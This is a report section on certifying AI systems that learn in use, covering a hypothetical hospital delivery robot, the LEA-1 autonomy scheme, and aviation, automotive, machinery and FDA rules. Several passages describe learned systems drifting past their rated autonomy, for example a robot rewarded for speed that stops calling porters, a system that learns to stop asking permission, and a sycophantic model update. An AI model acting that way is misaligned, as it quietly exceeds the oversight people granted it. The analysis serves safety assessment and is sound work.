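A scale based on how independently a system acts puts the taxi and the robot close together, although a thorough test stays valid for months for the taxi and less than half an hour for the robot. The same scale would put the medical adviser near the bottom, which makes it look safe. But the doctor using it learned to trust last month's version. If overnight training makes the program miss a drug interaction, she protects the patient only if she would have spotted the interaction herself. Feng and colleagues worry about approvals becoming rubber stamps. A program that changes overnight makes this worse, because a hundred correct recommendations give the doctor good reason to relax, even though they came from a version that no longer exists.

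The office agent is the hardest to assess. Suppose it can choose any colleague, website or other AI agent as a tutor, and it prefers tutors whose advice leads to approved work. Nobody can fill in the channel register in advance, because the agent has not yet chosen its channels. It may also come to prefer lenient tutors. An assessor can examine the rule the agent uses to select tutors or insist on a fixed list of permitted ones. If the list is fixed and people also decide what and when the agent learns, the agent becomes rule-bound, and the assessor can treat it like the delivery robot.

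### When a system outgrows its rating

The two kinds of autonomy are rated separately but are not independent, because what a system learns can make its acting rating wrong. Suppose the robot has to call a porter when a bed blocks the corridor. Waiting for the porter takes six minutes, and squeezing past the bed takes twenty seconds. If the learned parts have any influence on that choice, the reward for short delivery times will favour squeezing past. Calls might fall from eight per hundred deliveries to one while the number of blocked corridors stays the same. The robot would then be dealing with most blockages itself, although it is still rated as leaving them to porters. After a month with few calls, the porters may stop carrying the phone.

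Pittman points out that existing scales rate systems during design or testing, while behaviour in use may fall short of the stated level or exceed it. He proposes estimating the level from outside by comparing a system's sequence of actions with a human's. The score is an edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, and larger scores correspond to higher levels. The framework is theoretical, and as written it would oddly assign the lowest level to a car that drove entirely by itself exactly as a person would, because its score would be zero.

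For the robot, the manufacturer can use a simpler measure and compare the ratio of calls for help to blocked corridors with the ratio at certification. Better still, a part that doesn't learn should decide when to call a person. The fact that the ratings interact is therefore a reason to protect certain parts from learning and to lower the permitted autonomy of systems that learn freely. It isn't a reason to merge the ratings, because that would make it harder to see which one had changed.

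Some systems are designed to learn their level of autonomy. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that chooses both an action and a level of autonomy for it, such as asking permission first or acting alone. The system learns from human feedback how people are likely to react at each level, and it weighs the burden of their help against the benefit of working alone. Basich and colleagues tried the approach on robot delivery and autonomous driving.

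A simplified calculation with illustrative figures shows how such a system would raise its own autonomy level. Suppose asking a nurse takes one minute and acting against her wishes wastes twenty. Asking saves time on average as long as 20p > 1, where p is the chance that she would refuse, so the system should ask whenever p is above 5%. If it estimates p as 1/(n + 2) after n approvals and no refusals, a common rule for small samples, it stops asking after the eighteenth approval, when p has fallen to 5%. Careless taps on a screen count as much as considered approvals. Once the system stops asking, it also stops receiving approvals and refusals, so it can detect a change in conditions only when somebody intervenes.

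This kind of learning can still make a system safer, because the system can also discover where it is incompetent and ask a person more often. For certification, it seems best to let the system lower its own level at any time but require a person's agreement to raise it above a fixed ceiling.

### Levels of Earned Autonomy

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a 9 September preprint from the robotics-governance company Wybe Labs, proposes a scheme that sets such a ceiling and explicitly includes learning. The scheme, LEA-1:2026 (Levels of Earned Autonomy), is the third layer of a larger architecture called Autonomous Robotics Compliance. The two layers below it are a safety test of the AI model and an independent assessment of the whole robot.

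The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and LEA is a draft with comments due by 30 November 2026. No regulator or standards body has adopted it. The company wrote two of the three layers, so it has an interest in their success. Eide and Holt acknowledge most of this and describe the numbers as unvalidated proposals.

LEA rates permissions, which it calls "grants", rather than robots. Each grant allows one robot to do one class of task at one site, so the same robot may hold a different grant in the building next door. A year before Eide and Holt wrote, Feng and colleagues had tied autonomy certificates to a specification and an environment. Eide and Holt overlook these certificates when they say that no existing framework puts into practice the difference between what a system is able to do and what it is permitted to do. LEA goes further than the certificates by including learning and by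 making permission depend on a record of service.

Each grant has an autonomy level from A0 to A5. A robot is under remote control at A0, assists at A1, and performs tasks under supervision at A2. A3 is conditional autonomy, A4 is limited high autonomy, and A5 is open autonomy without supervision or limits. No robot can obtain A5, because Eide and Holt think the evidence can't yet support it.

The learning mode then sets a maximum:

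| Learning mode | How the learned parts change | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| LM0 | They are frozen | A4 |
| LM1 | Gated updates, in versioned releases with regression tests | A4 |
| LM2 | The robot learns on site | A3 |
| LM3 | The robot learns from a whole fleet | A2, unless each site has its own gate |

Frozen systems and systems with gated updates have the same maximum autonomy level. This makes sense because in both, each version is static and gets a check before it acts. Fleet learning has the lowest maximum, presumably because one bad update can reach every site. Eide and Holt don't give the maximum for a fleet with gates at each site, but A4 would be consistent with their treatment of other gated updates.

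Contact with people also limits the autonomy level. Physical assistance, such as steadying a patient, can't go above A2, and clinical actions can't go above A1. If the learning and contact limits differ, the lower one applies. A robot that learns on site and helps patients to stand is therefore limited to A2 by the contact rule, and freezing its weights would not raise that limit.

A new grant is provisional. For a robot at A3 that works near people in an institution, Eide and Holt suggest four conditions for "earned" status:

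- at least 400 hours of supervised operation in that task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours that are attributable to the robot's behaviour
- at least 98% "fallback integrity"
- no unresolved incident involving a minor injury, a near miss or anything worse

At the minimum of 400 hours, the limit allows only one intervention, and that is too little experience to establish so low a rate with much confidence. Fallback integrity concerns what the robot does when something unexpected happens. The robot must secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. If it gets out of trouble by luck, it loses points even if no harm results. This is a good rule for a learning system, because a reward based on outcomes would reinforce whatever the robot did before it got lucky.

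If the robot fails the conditions for keeping its grant, the scheme suspends the grant and lowers the robot by one autonomy level without waiting for a human decision. A minor injury or near miss also leads to automatic suspension, and a serious injury, or any harm to a vulnerable person, leads to revocation. For example, if the robot has to stay within the same limit of 0.25 over every 400 hours, a second intervention in that period would raise its rate to 0.5 and move it from A3 to A2.

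Automatic demotion avoids the familiar problem of a hospital postponing the decision to restrict a robot it depends on. But Eide and Holt don't say whether a suspended robot may keep working at the lower level. If it may, the hospital needs someone to supervise it immediately, possibly in the middle of the night. The count of interventions also depends on people intervening and recording it, so careless supervision improves the robot's score.

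For a continually learning robot, the main weakness is that demotion leaves the faulty version in place. In the earlier example, the speed model raised its speed during a quiet fortnight on a ward with few visitors. The intervention rate would have been low throughout, so the grant would have stayed at A3 until visiting resumed. Demotion after the first accident would then add a supervisor, but the robot would still be set to drive at 1.2 metres per second. Demotion ought to also halt learning and restore an earlier version.

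Nobody can enforce the learning limits yet either. Eide and Holt acknowledge that the necessary audit logs, consistency checks and proofs of which version is running are not yet fully specified. Their learning modes also classify a robot by how updates reach it, which is only part of autonomy in learning. A robot that learns on site from three approved channels and one that picks its own tutors would both be in LM2, but the second rating proposed above would separate them.

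### Rating the delivery robot

The robot's manufacturer originally planned to send it a tested release every quarter. An assessor can rate that design in five steps.

The assessor first defines the task as deliveries and the site as one hospital. SAE's levels don't apply, because they cover motor vehicles on roads. In LEA's terms, the hospital would be a certified institution, and experience gained in a warehouse would not count towards the grant.

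The next step is to rate the robot's autonomy in acting by what people do during a delivery. Staff load the robot, it drives alone, and a porter comes when it calls. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the staff are approvers, which puts the robot at level 4. On LEA's scale, the closest match is A3. The robot passes and talks to people but doesn't handle them, and this contact sets no lower limit.

The assessor then rates autonomy in learning for each part. The network that detects people is frozen. The speed and route models change only in the quarterly releases, after testing, so they are rated "released". The robot therefore belongs in LM1, which permits up to A4, so A3 is available.

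The assessor then looks for ways learning could change the acting rating. The important one is a change to the rule for calling a porter. Engineers should keep that rule outside the speed and route models and check that no reward can change it.

Finally, the assessor sets the starting level. Eide and Holt describe a similar case, a robot with gated updates that delivers meals in a care home. It starts at A2 with provisional status and a target of A3. In their invented assessment, the robot averages 857 points but gets only conditional approval because it scores 720 for handling unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750. The delivery robot should also start at A2, with staff supervising it until it has met the conditions for A3.

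Now suppose that the robot has earned A3 and the manufacturer switches on learning after every delivery. The speed and route models become rule-bound, and the robot moves from LM1 to LM2. The table compares the two arrangements, along with a version in which an untested fleet model arrives every night:

| | Tested quarterly release | Learning on site | Untested nightly fleet model |
|---|---|---|---|
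| LEA learning mode | LM1 | LM2 | LM3 |
| Autonomy in learning | Released | Rule-bound | Rule-bound |
| Highest level under LEA | A4 | A3 | A2 |
| Versions in 400 hours on duty | 1 | 1,000 | About 17 |

LM2 permits A3, so the switch does not lower the robot's autonomy level. A hospital that looked only at that level would see no difference between a robot with four tested versions a year and one with 1,800 untested versions a month. The learning limit would affect only a robot that had already reached A4.

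Learning on site changes the evidence behind the autonomy level. With quarterly releases, all 400 supervised hours can come from the version that stays in service. When the system learns on site, those hours are spread over 1,000 versions, at 24 minutes each, and take about 17 days if every hour on duty counts. If only driving time counts, at ten minutes a delivery, they take 40 days and include 2,400 versions. A good record then supports the claim that this learning process, in these conditions, has tended to produce acceptable versions. It is weak evidence about the next version, and weaker still if the hospital changes its visiting hours.

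Eide and Holt don't say whether a change of learning mode cancels earned status. It should, because the robot earned its status as a different kind of system. The hospital should return it to A2 with provisional status on the day of the switch and collect the 400 hours again, preferably over both quiet and busy weeks. If the manufacturer later replaces on-site learning with the untested fleet model, A2 becomes the maximum, and the robot can't work without supervision however good its record is.

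## Checking whether the sector requires a frozen version

A hospital can ignore LEA's limits, which are one company's proposal, but it must follow the law and standards of its own sector, and some of these rule out systems that learn in use. Often a standard covers only frozen models, so the maker of a learning system has no recognised way to show that it complies. This is more common than an outright ban, which few texts contain, so an assessor should read the scope clause first.

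### Why aviation wants a fixed item

Aviation engineers start from what the aircraft must do and break it into more detailed requirements. For example, "warn the crew of terrain ahead" becomes a requirement on the warning system, then a requirement on one piece of its software, and finally lines of code with tests. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. They must also examine equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

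DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires engineers to trace requirements down to code and code back up to requirements. Tracing down reveals requirements that no code fulfils, and tracing up reveals code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. Engineers also keep each item under configuration control, which means they give it an identifier and record every change to it, so that each test result can be matched to the exact version tested.

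Freezing a neural network's weights doesn't make the network traceable to its requirements. The FAA explains that the designer of a learned system can't derive requirements that directly describe the network, because the lowest-level requirements are the network itself. For example, nobody can trace one of its thousands of weights back to a requirement such as "warn the crew". The usual analysis of failure modes is also harder, because engineers may be unable to identify the network's anomalous behaviour in advance.

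*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes part of the problem to determinism. It argues that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output, and that a trained network doesn't satisfy this assumption. That seems wrong for a frozen network, which normally gives the same output each time. The FAA describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic. The paper makes a stronger point when it says that the requirements document specifies neither the training process nor the weights.

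The distinction matters here because a frozen network remains a single, identifiable version. Engineers can't explain each weight, but they can test the whole network and link the results to that version. If the network learns in flight, they can't link the results to a fixed version either, and configuration control has to record changes that the aircraft made by itself.

### Learning assurance and the W

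Regulators and industry have tried to replace the missing traces with evidence about data and training. EASA calls this "learning assurance" in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Learning assurance covers the planned work that justifies confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model will perform well enough on unseen data.

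The process has the shape of a W, or two Vs side by side:

1. Developers define the conditions in which the model must work, then collect data that represent them.
2. They train the model and verify it, which completes the first V.
3. They write an exact description of the trained model.
4. Engineers implement that description on the aircraft's hardware.
5. They verify that the implemented model still behaves like the trained one, which completes the second V.

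*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) covers the step from the first V to the second. The model description handed over leaves out the learning rate and the loss function because only training uses them. It therefore contains no instructions for further learning on the aircraft.

Even with those two items added, the second V would need a different test, probably of whether the changed model stays within limits set beforehand. Its current verification shows that the model on the aircraft matches the model that passed the first V. An update in flight deliberately makes the two differ, so repeating the comparison later would not distinguish useful learning from an implementation fault.

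### What the FAA and EASA accept

The FAA's 2024 roadmap treats learning systems as a research topic. The agency is concerned that a system may adapt in a way that degrades its performance and makes it less safe than it was at approval, or that it may learn something inaccurate or true only of an unusual situation. It says such systems may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring and recurrent certification.

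Recurrent certification would not be enough by itself for the hospital delivery robot. An annual examination would test a version 21,900 updates later than the one that passed the year before, and it would show nothing about the versions in between. It could still catch slow decline, provided that something else limits what a single update can do.

The FAA's roadmap doesn't prohibit learning systems, and the agency expects to gain experience through individual projects. For these projects it uses "issue papers", documents in which the agency and one applicant settle how a novel design can show compliance. A company could in principle propose a learning system this way, but it would have to persuade the agency without a published method. The FAA also advises beginning with low-risk uses, which suggests starting with experimental aircraft and small drones.

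The FAA is less strict about AI used off the aircraft. One of its examples is maintenance software that compares a component with a digital model of it and calls for preventive work when the two diverge. The roadmap says that AI can make this comparison more thorough, "particularly when the system is allowed to learn over time". If the software learns something wrong, it might call for a needless inspection or miss a worn part. Missing a worn part is serious, but fixed inspection intervals can limit the damage, and there is no comparable safeguard during a landing.

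The roadmap is marked Version I, and the FAA planned to update it periodically. The FAA does not appear to have published a later version, so the 2024 position still applies.

EASA's Issue 02 guidelines are more explicit. They cover offline learning, with the model "frozen" at the time of approval, and exclude online learning, reinforcement learning, and AI that acts without full human oversight.

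EASA will at first exclude even frozen models from the most critical aviation functions. Aviation engineers assign each item a development assurance level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have, with A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous ones and C for major ones. EASA will initially accept no machine learning in items at level A or B. For models trained on unlabelled data it accepts only level D, because the methods for showing that they generalise are less mature. A model trained on unlabelled sensor data would therefore face a stricter limit than one trained on labelled examples, even if all its training took place before approval.

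Issue 02 is not law, and EASA says it isn't definitive guidance either. It describes what applicants can expect until formal rules arrive. EASA can apply it to a particular project through a certification review item, much as the FAA uses issue papers. An applicant with an online learning system would therefore have to negotiate again, this time starting from a document that excludes the system.

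On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning will come later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's summary doesn't mention learning in operation. The comment period is over, but Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses. EASA plans a second proposal for the individual fields of aviation.

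The Concept Paper's Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft, adds reinforcement learning and level 3, but neither addition implies a change to the "frozen" condition. Developers can finish all the reinforcement learning before approval, and EASA did not mention learning in operation in its announcement. An applicant who wants to rely on Issue 03 should look for an explicit change to the condition.

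### The industry standard

SAE and its European counterpart for aviation equipment, EUROCAE, are writing the standard that applicants are most likely to use, a single text numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. In SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, the joint committee restricts the first issue to "non-adaptive" machine learning that developers train offline on labelled data because, it says, preventing online learning limits risk.

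Applicants also can't use the draft for functions above level C. Air traffic systems have their own scales, and there the draft goes one level further than EASA's Issue 02. It allows software assurance level 2, while EASA initially excludes levels 1 and 2. EASA could therefore turn down a level 2 application that follows the draft standard.

The presentation shows that the committee is far from accepting learning in use. Under one principle in it, a deployed model is software, and it is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That works only where someone can decide once whether the model is correct and qualified, as with a frozen model.

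The standard is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot, and in August 2025 it was aiming to publish in June 2026. At the end of October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the text as a draft with a target of 31 December. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027. The group lists no planned document devoted to learning in operation, so a recognised method for it is probably years away.

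The standard will be formally voluntary, but *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) anticipates that regulators will recognise it as a means of compliance. A company that follows a recognised standard can assume it meets the underlying rule, while one that doesn't has to show equivalent safety in its own way, which usually costs more and takes longer. "Non-adaptive" is therefore nearly a requirement for any firm that needs a predictable approval date.

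### Road vehicles

Car makers in Europe, Japan and many other countries need type approval, in which an authority approves one design and the maker then builds copies of it. The technical rules come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its working party on automated vehicles reached a preliminary consensus in 2021 against self-learning in use. The consensus was not binding, but type approval helps explain it. If each car learned from its own driver, cars of the same approved type would soon differ from the approved design and from each other.

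UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, is the binding rule on software changes. Car makers must run an audited system for managing updates and assess whether an update affects anything covered by the type approval. If it does, they need the authority's agreement before installing it. An identification number can mark the approved software, and Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, provides for a similar number.

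Regulation 156 covers updates that a manufacturer prepares and sends out. A car that changed its own weights would not fit this process well, since nobody would have assessed the change and the identification number would stay the same. In practice, anything that affects approved functions therefore needs a frozen version, but a seat that learns its owner's preferred position does not. UNECE has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, and anyone seeking approval under it should check its definition of a modification and any clause on AI.

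The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so learning after sale would not alter a version that an authority had approved. A manufacturer must still recall cars with a safety defect, and it would struggle to identify which cars had learned the defective behaviour.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives voluntary guidance on AI safety in road vehicles. It also covers monitoring in the field after release and retraining based on the results. This suits a manufacturer that collects data from its cars and issues new versions, but it helps much less when the cars learn by themselves.

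### Machinery and robots

The answer is different for the delivery robot, which is machinery under EU law. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets conditions for machines that learn in use. The 2006 directive it replaces doesn't mention machine learning.

If a machine learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function, the Regulation requires an independent body to assess the product. Makers of most machinery may declare compliance themselves. The risk assessment must include hazards the manufacturer can foresee from the machine's intended evolution, and the machine must not go beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer also sets limits for the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly includes the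 learning phase.

The Regulation therefore accepts learning in use within limits, whereas EASA's guidance excludes it. The hard part is showing that the limits hold for every version the learning could produce.

If the robot's speed model alone sets how slowly it passes a patient, the model ensures a safety function, and the independent body has to assess it. The manufacturer could instead add a simple fixed controller that enforces a maximum speed near people, whatever speed the model outputs. The learned part would then mainly affect punctuality, and the manufacturer could argue that the fixed controller ensures safety. An assessor should test that argument by checking what would happen if the speed model always output 1.2 metres per second. If someone could still be injured, the fixed controller doesn't ensure safety on its own.

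The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers the robot's detection network, which is frozen. A literal reading excludes a model that stopped changing before sale, but a broader one would include any behaviour that came from machine learning. The manufacturer should ask the independent body for a written interpretation before completing the design.

Functional-safety standards, which cover systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, have traditionally discouraged systems that change themselves. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from 1 to 4. For grades 2 to 4, its 2010 edition advises against software that reconfigures itself dynamically and against using AI to correct faults.

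ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can assure it. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties a system needs and methods to achieve them. For Class III, engineers can't yet do this. The report sets no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it, but its successor, TS 22440, is meant to set them.

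Under these definitions, the same learning method could fall into different classes. A gain that can move only between 0.8 and 1.4 is arguably Class II, because engineers can test the range and the changes within it. An agent that chooses its own tutors looks like Class III, which is a good reason to keep it away from safety functions.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, prescribes no particular design. The developer has to build a safety case and keep it valid as the product changes. The standard does not rule out a continually learning system, but the developer must argue that the unexamined versions are acceptable. This gives developers more freedom than a standard that excludes such systems from its scope, but it also makes a weak argument that looks complete easier to write.

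### The argument over frozen versions

The strongest reason to freeze a version is that evidence about it accumulates. If 200 robots run the same software for a year, an incident in one hospital is evidence about all of them, and so is a year without incidents. If each robot learns separately, the manufacturer has only 200 short histories of versions that no longer exist.

Freezing also helps people work with the system and find out why it failed. The FAA stresses that pilots need a solid understanding of the modes, operation and malfunctions of their automation. They get that understanding from training, which goes out of date if the automation changes between flights. After an accident, investigators can rerun a frozen version on the recorded data. They can do this with a learning system only if it saved the exact version in use at the time.

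Another reason to require a frozen version is that aviation regulation relies on the designer taking responsibility for the design. A designer can do this for a version that the company has tested. If an airline's routes and its pilots' habits have since shaped the system, the designer can fairly object that others contributed to the result. An injured passenger might then have to wait while they dispute each party's share of the responsibility.

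The main objection is that a frozen system performs worse as its surroundings change, even though its weights stay the same. Suppose the hospital moves the children's ward to a corridor that used to be quiet. A robot with a frozen speed model will keep driving there at 1.2 metres per second until somebody intervenes, whereas one that learns might slow down after a few days. Abel and colleagues' switching environment is a simpler example, in which agents that kept learning outperformed those that stopped.

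How much this costs depends on how old the data behind the current version are. Suppose the robot's score on current conditions falls by d points a week after the manufacturer stops collecting data. Testing and approval take L weeks, and the manufacturer releases a new version every T weeks. The data are L weeks old when a version enters service and L + T weeks old when the next one replaces it. The average loss is therefore

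average loss = d(L + T/2)

With an illustrative decline of 0.2 points a week and the three-week test campaign, the loss looks like this:

| Testing and approval (L) | Release interval (T) | Average loss | Loss just before replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 13 weeks | 1.9 points | 3.2 points |
| 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 1.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 weeks | 1 week | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 week | 4 weeks | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |

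More frequent releases reduce the average loss, but not below 0.6 points if each test campaign takes three weeks. Monthly releases with a one-week campaign give the same average loss as continuous releases with a three-week one. The manufacturer will therefore want to shorten the tests, and an assessor should ask what the shorter campaign leaves out.

The objection is weaker where surroundings change slowly. Runway markings follow international standards, so a landing system approved this year will encounter much the same markings next year. The FAA asks developers of learned AI to consider from the start the full range of conditions the product will meet during its life. If conditions later fall outside that range, the airline and manufacturer handle the change through the same safety programme they use for other equipment. This approach is realistic for runways but much less so for a hospital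 that rearranges its wards every year.

Learning in use doesn't reliably fix decay either. The system learns whatever the feedback rewards, so a robot rewarded for short trips might never slow down outside the new children's ward. It can also adapt to a fault or a temporary disturbance, as Rimawi's robot arm did when the researchers altered its camera images.

On balance, the case for freezing is convincing where a single error can kill and conditions change slowly, as in most of aviation. It is weaker for functions that only affect convenience, and for adjustments so small that engineers can test their whole range. A blanket rule treats all of these alike, but an authority can enforce it because comparing two versions is far easier than judging a learning process.

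### Learning offline and approving each version

Most sectors keep some of the benefit of experience. The system records data in use, the manufacturer trains a new version elsewhere, and the new version replaces the old one only after approval. The FAA describes this process for aircraft, and cars are expected to change the same way under UN Regulation 156. European air traffic services work similarly. According to EASA, a provider manages changes to equipment, procedures and staff together under one process, and the competent authority approves the complete change.

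The delivery robot would return to the tested quarterly release. Engineers would then have time to check the recorded data before anything learns from it. They can discard readings from a faulty scanner, or notice that one person entered "1.2" seventeen times. The FAA adds that even if nobody trains on the data from service, it shows how well the current version is working and how urgently it needs correcting.

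Under the quarterly schedule, a nurse's correction takes three to sixteen weeks to affect the robot's speed. The hospital can avoid most of this delay by giving staff a separate setting that caps the speed in a corridor. The cap takes effect immediately and involves no learning, and the manufacturer can test every permitted value before release. Settings of this kind can provide much of what people want from a robot that learns on site.

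If every new version needs a full review, the manufacturer will either release rarely and accept declining performance, or describe its changes as too small to need one. The FAA wants "sufficient and proportional" assurance methods for revisions. The manufacturer and the authority could meet this need by agreeing in advance which changes are allowed, as is already done for medical devices.

The table sets out how the main texts answer the question of whether a system may learn in use.

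| Sector | Text | Date | Legal force | May the system learn in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, US | FAA roadmap, Version I | 2024 | Statement of plans; not binding | No published method; a research topic |
| Aviation, EU | EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Interim guidance; not binding | Outside its scope; the model is frozen at approval |
| Aviation, EU | NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | Proposed specifications | Not mentioned in EASA's summary |
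| Aviation, EU | EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | June 2026 | Draft guidance | Not mentioned in EASA's announcement, which adds reinforcement learning |
| Aviation, international | ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; target December 2026 | Voluntary; likely to become a recognised means of compliance | No, in the first issue |
| Road vehicles | UNECE working party's preliminary consensus | 2021 | None | No |
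| Road vehicles | UN Regulation 156 | In force since January 2021 | Binding in countries that apply it | In effect no, for functions covered by type approval |
| Road vehicles | ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary | Best suited to retraining and new releases |
| Machinery, EU | Machinery Regulation | 2023; applies from January 2027 | Binding | Yes, within limits, with independent assessment if it ensures a safety function |
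| Electronic safety systems | IEC 61508 | 2010 edition | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Advises against dynamic reconfiguration at grades 2 to 4 |
| AI in safety functions | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | Informative only | Depends on whether engineers can assure the technology |
| Autonomous products | UL 4600 | First published 2020 | Voluntary | Yes, if the safety case supports it |

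## Specifying in advance which changes are allowed

A manufacturer that expects its system to change can ask the authority to approve a range of future changes together with the first version. Changes inside the range then need no new application. This approach is most developed for medical devices, because the usual procedure suits AI badly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. A significant change generally requires another application. The delivery robot makes 9,720 updates in 162 days, which is how long the median device authorised in 2024 waited for a decision, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and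 colleagues, 2025).

### From locked algorithms to change plans

The FDA introduced the idea in an April 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may later produce a different output. The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then typically used locked algorithms.

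The paper also separates learning from updating. Learning determines how the algorithm should change, and updating puts the new version into use. The maker or someone else can test the new version between these two steps. A device that keeps learning but updates only after passing a test would be static in the terms used here, even if its maker calls it adaptive.

The 2019 proposal asked manufacturers to describe how the algorithm could change and how they would make those changes safely. The FDA called the range of possible changes a "region of potential changes" around the original device. A manufacturer could not use such a plan to turn software authorised to track the healing of scars into software that diagnoses melanoma, because a mistake in diagnosis would be far more serious.

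The FDA thought it might need new legal powers for this, and Congress provided them in December 2022. A manufacturer no longer has to apply again for a change consistent with an approved plan. The FDA finalised its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* in December 2024 and issued the current edition in August 2025. It recommends the same three parts, but a manufacturer should check any detail taken from the 2024 text against the current edition.

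The 2024 guidance is stricter than the 2019 proposal in one respect. In 2019 the FDA was willing to consider plans that would change a device's intended use, for example from spotting early signs of a disease to helping make a definitive diagnosis. Under the guidance, every planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA says it would find it hard to judge in advance whether a device would still be safe and effective after most changes to the conditions or patients it is for.

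The guidance isn't binding, but if a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have it seized.

### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. In one of its hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms while keeping the share of real cases it catches within a fixed margin of the original device's. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go into use without a new application.

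In a variation on the example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer has to apply again before it can advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. A plan therefore excludes even improvements that nobody anticipated. The exclusion makes sense here because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm, and the FDA has never assessed that use.

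The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance evaluation and how updates reach users. The manufacturer has to keep test data away from the people and software developing the model, and set the pass marks and statistical tests beforehand. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, it records the failure and leaves the change out.

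A manufacturer has to follow the plan's protocol as well as its list of changes. In another of the FDA's examples, the plan for software that recommends ventilator settings allows retraining for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to change the reference standard, which is the method that determines the right answer for each test case. It then needs a new application, even though the plan listed the retraining. The FDA suggests a table that links every planned change to the methods for data, retraining, testing and release, which an assessor can use to find changes that have no test.

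The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes. The manufacturer compares the unchanged device with a version that has only one of the changes, repeats this for each change, and explains how the tests control the risks. The manufacturer must also discuss how the changes affect one another and the combined effect of all the changes. These last two points matter most for a system that makes thousands of small changes, but a manufacturer can easily address them with just a sentence of reassurance.

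### Automatic and site-specific updates

The FDA's guidance uses the term "continuous learning" for devices whose software installs updates without a person's involvement. The FDA says it will consider plans for such devices but that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries or "guardrails" around the automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. The FDA's guidance is more open to continuous learning than EASA's, but it doesn't specify which guardrails would be enough.

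"Automatic" here means that no person installs the update. Automatic updates still need testing, since the rule about leaving out failed changes has no exception for them. A device that followed the guidance closely would use software to test each new version before running it, and would count as static if the test was good enough. A manufacturer might argue instead that testing the whole permitted range once covers every version inside it, as with the wheel controller's gain, but this is much harder to show for a neural network.

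Updates may also differ between hospitals or patients. The manufacturer then has to say which local conditions justify a change, how often updates will come, and how the labelling will describe the version at each site. Two hundred robots that each learn on site would produce 12,000 versions a day. No label could describe each version, so it would have to give the permitted range and the robot's recent performance.

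An automatic process also needs a way to judge whether an update is good, and developers increasingly use language models for this. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA asked in a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices how a machine that supervises another machine should itself be evaluated, but did not say what evidence it wants for a change that an AI judge selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any such change under the plan's protocol. Nobody has tested the proposal, and much of the evidence behind it comes from preprints. Still, GPT-4o's sycophantic update showed the risk of using the same signal to train a model and to help decide whether to release it.

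### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use change plans. Almarie and colleagues found them in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The consultancy Innolitics counted 30 of 295 for 2025, or 10%, in its *2025 Year in Review*. A research letter covering 2023 to 2025 also concluded that most manufacturers don't use them, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

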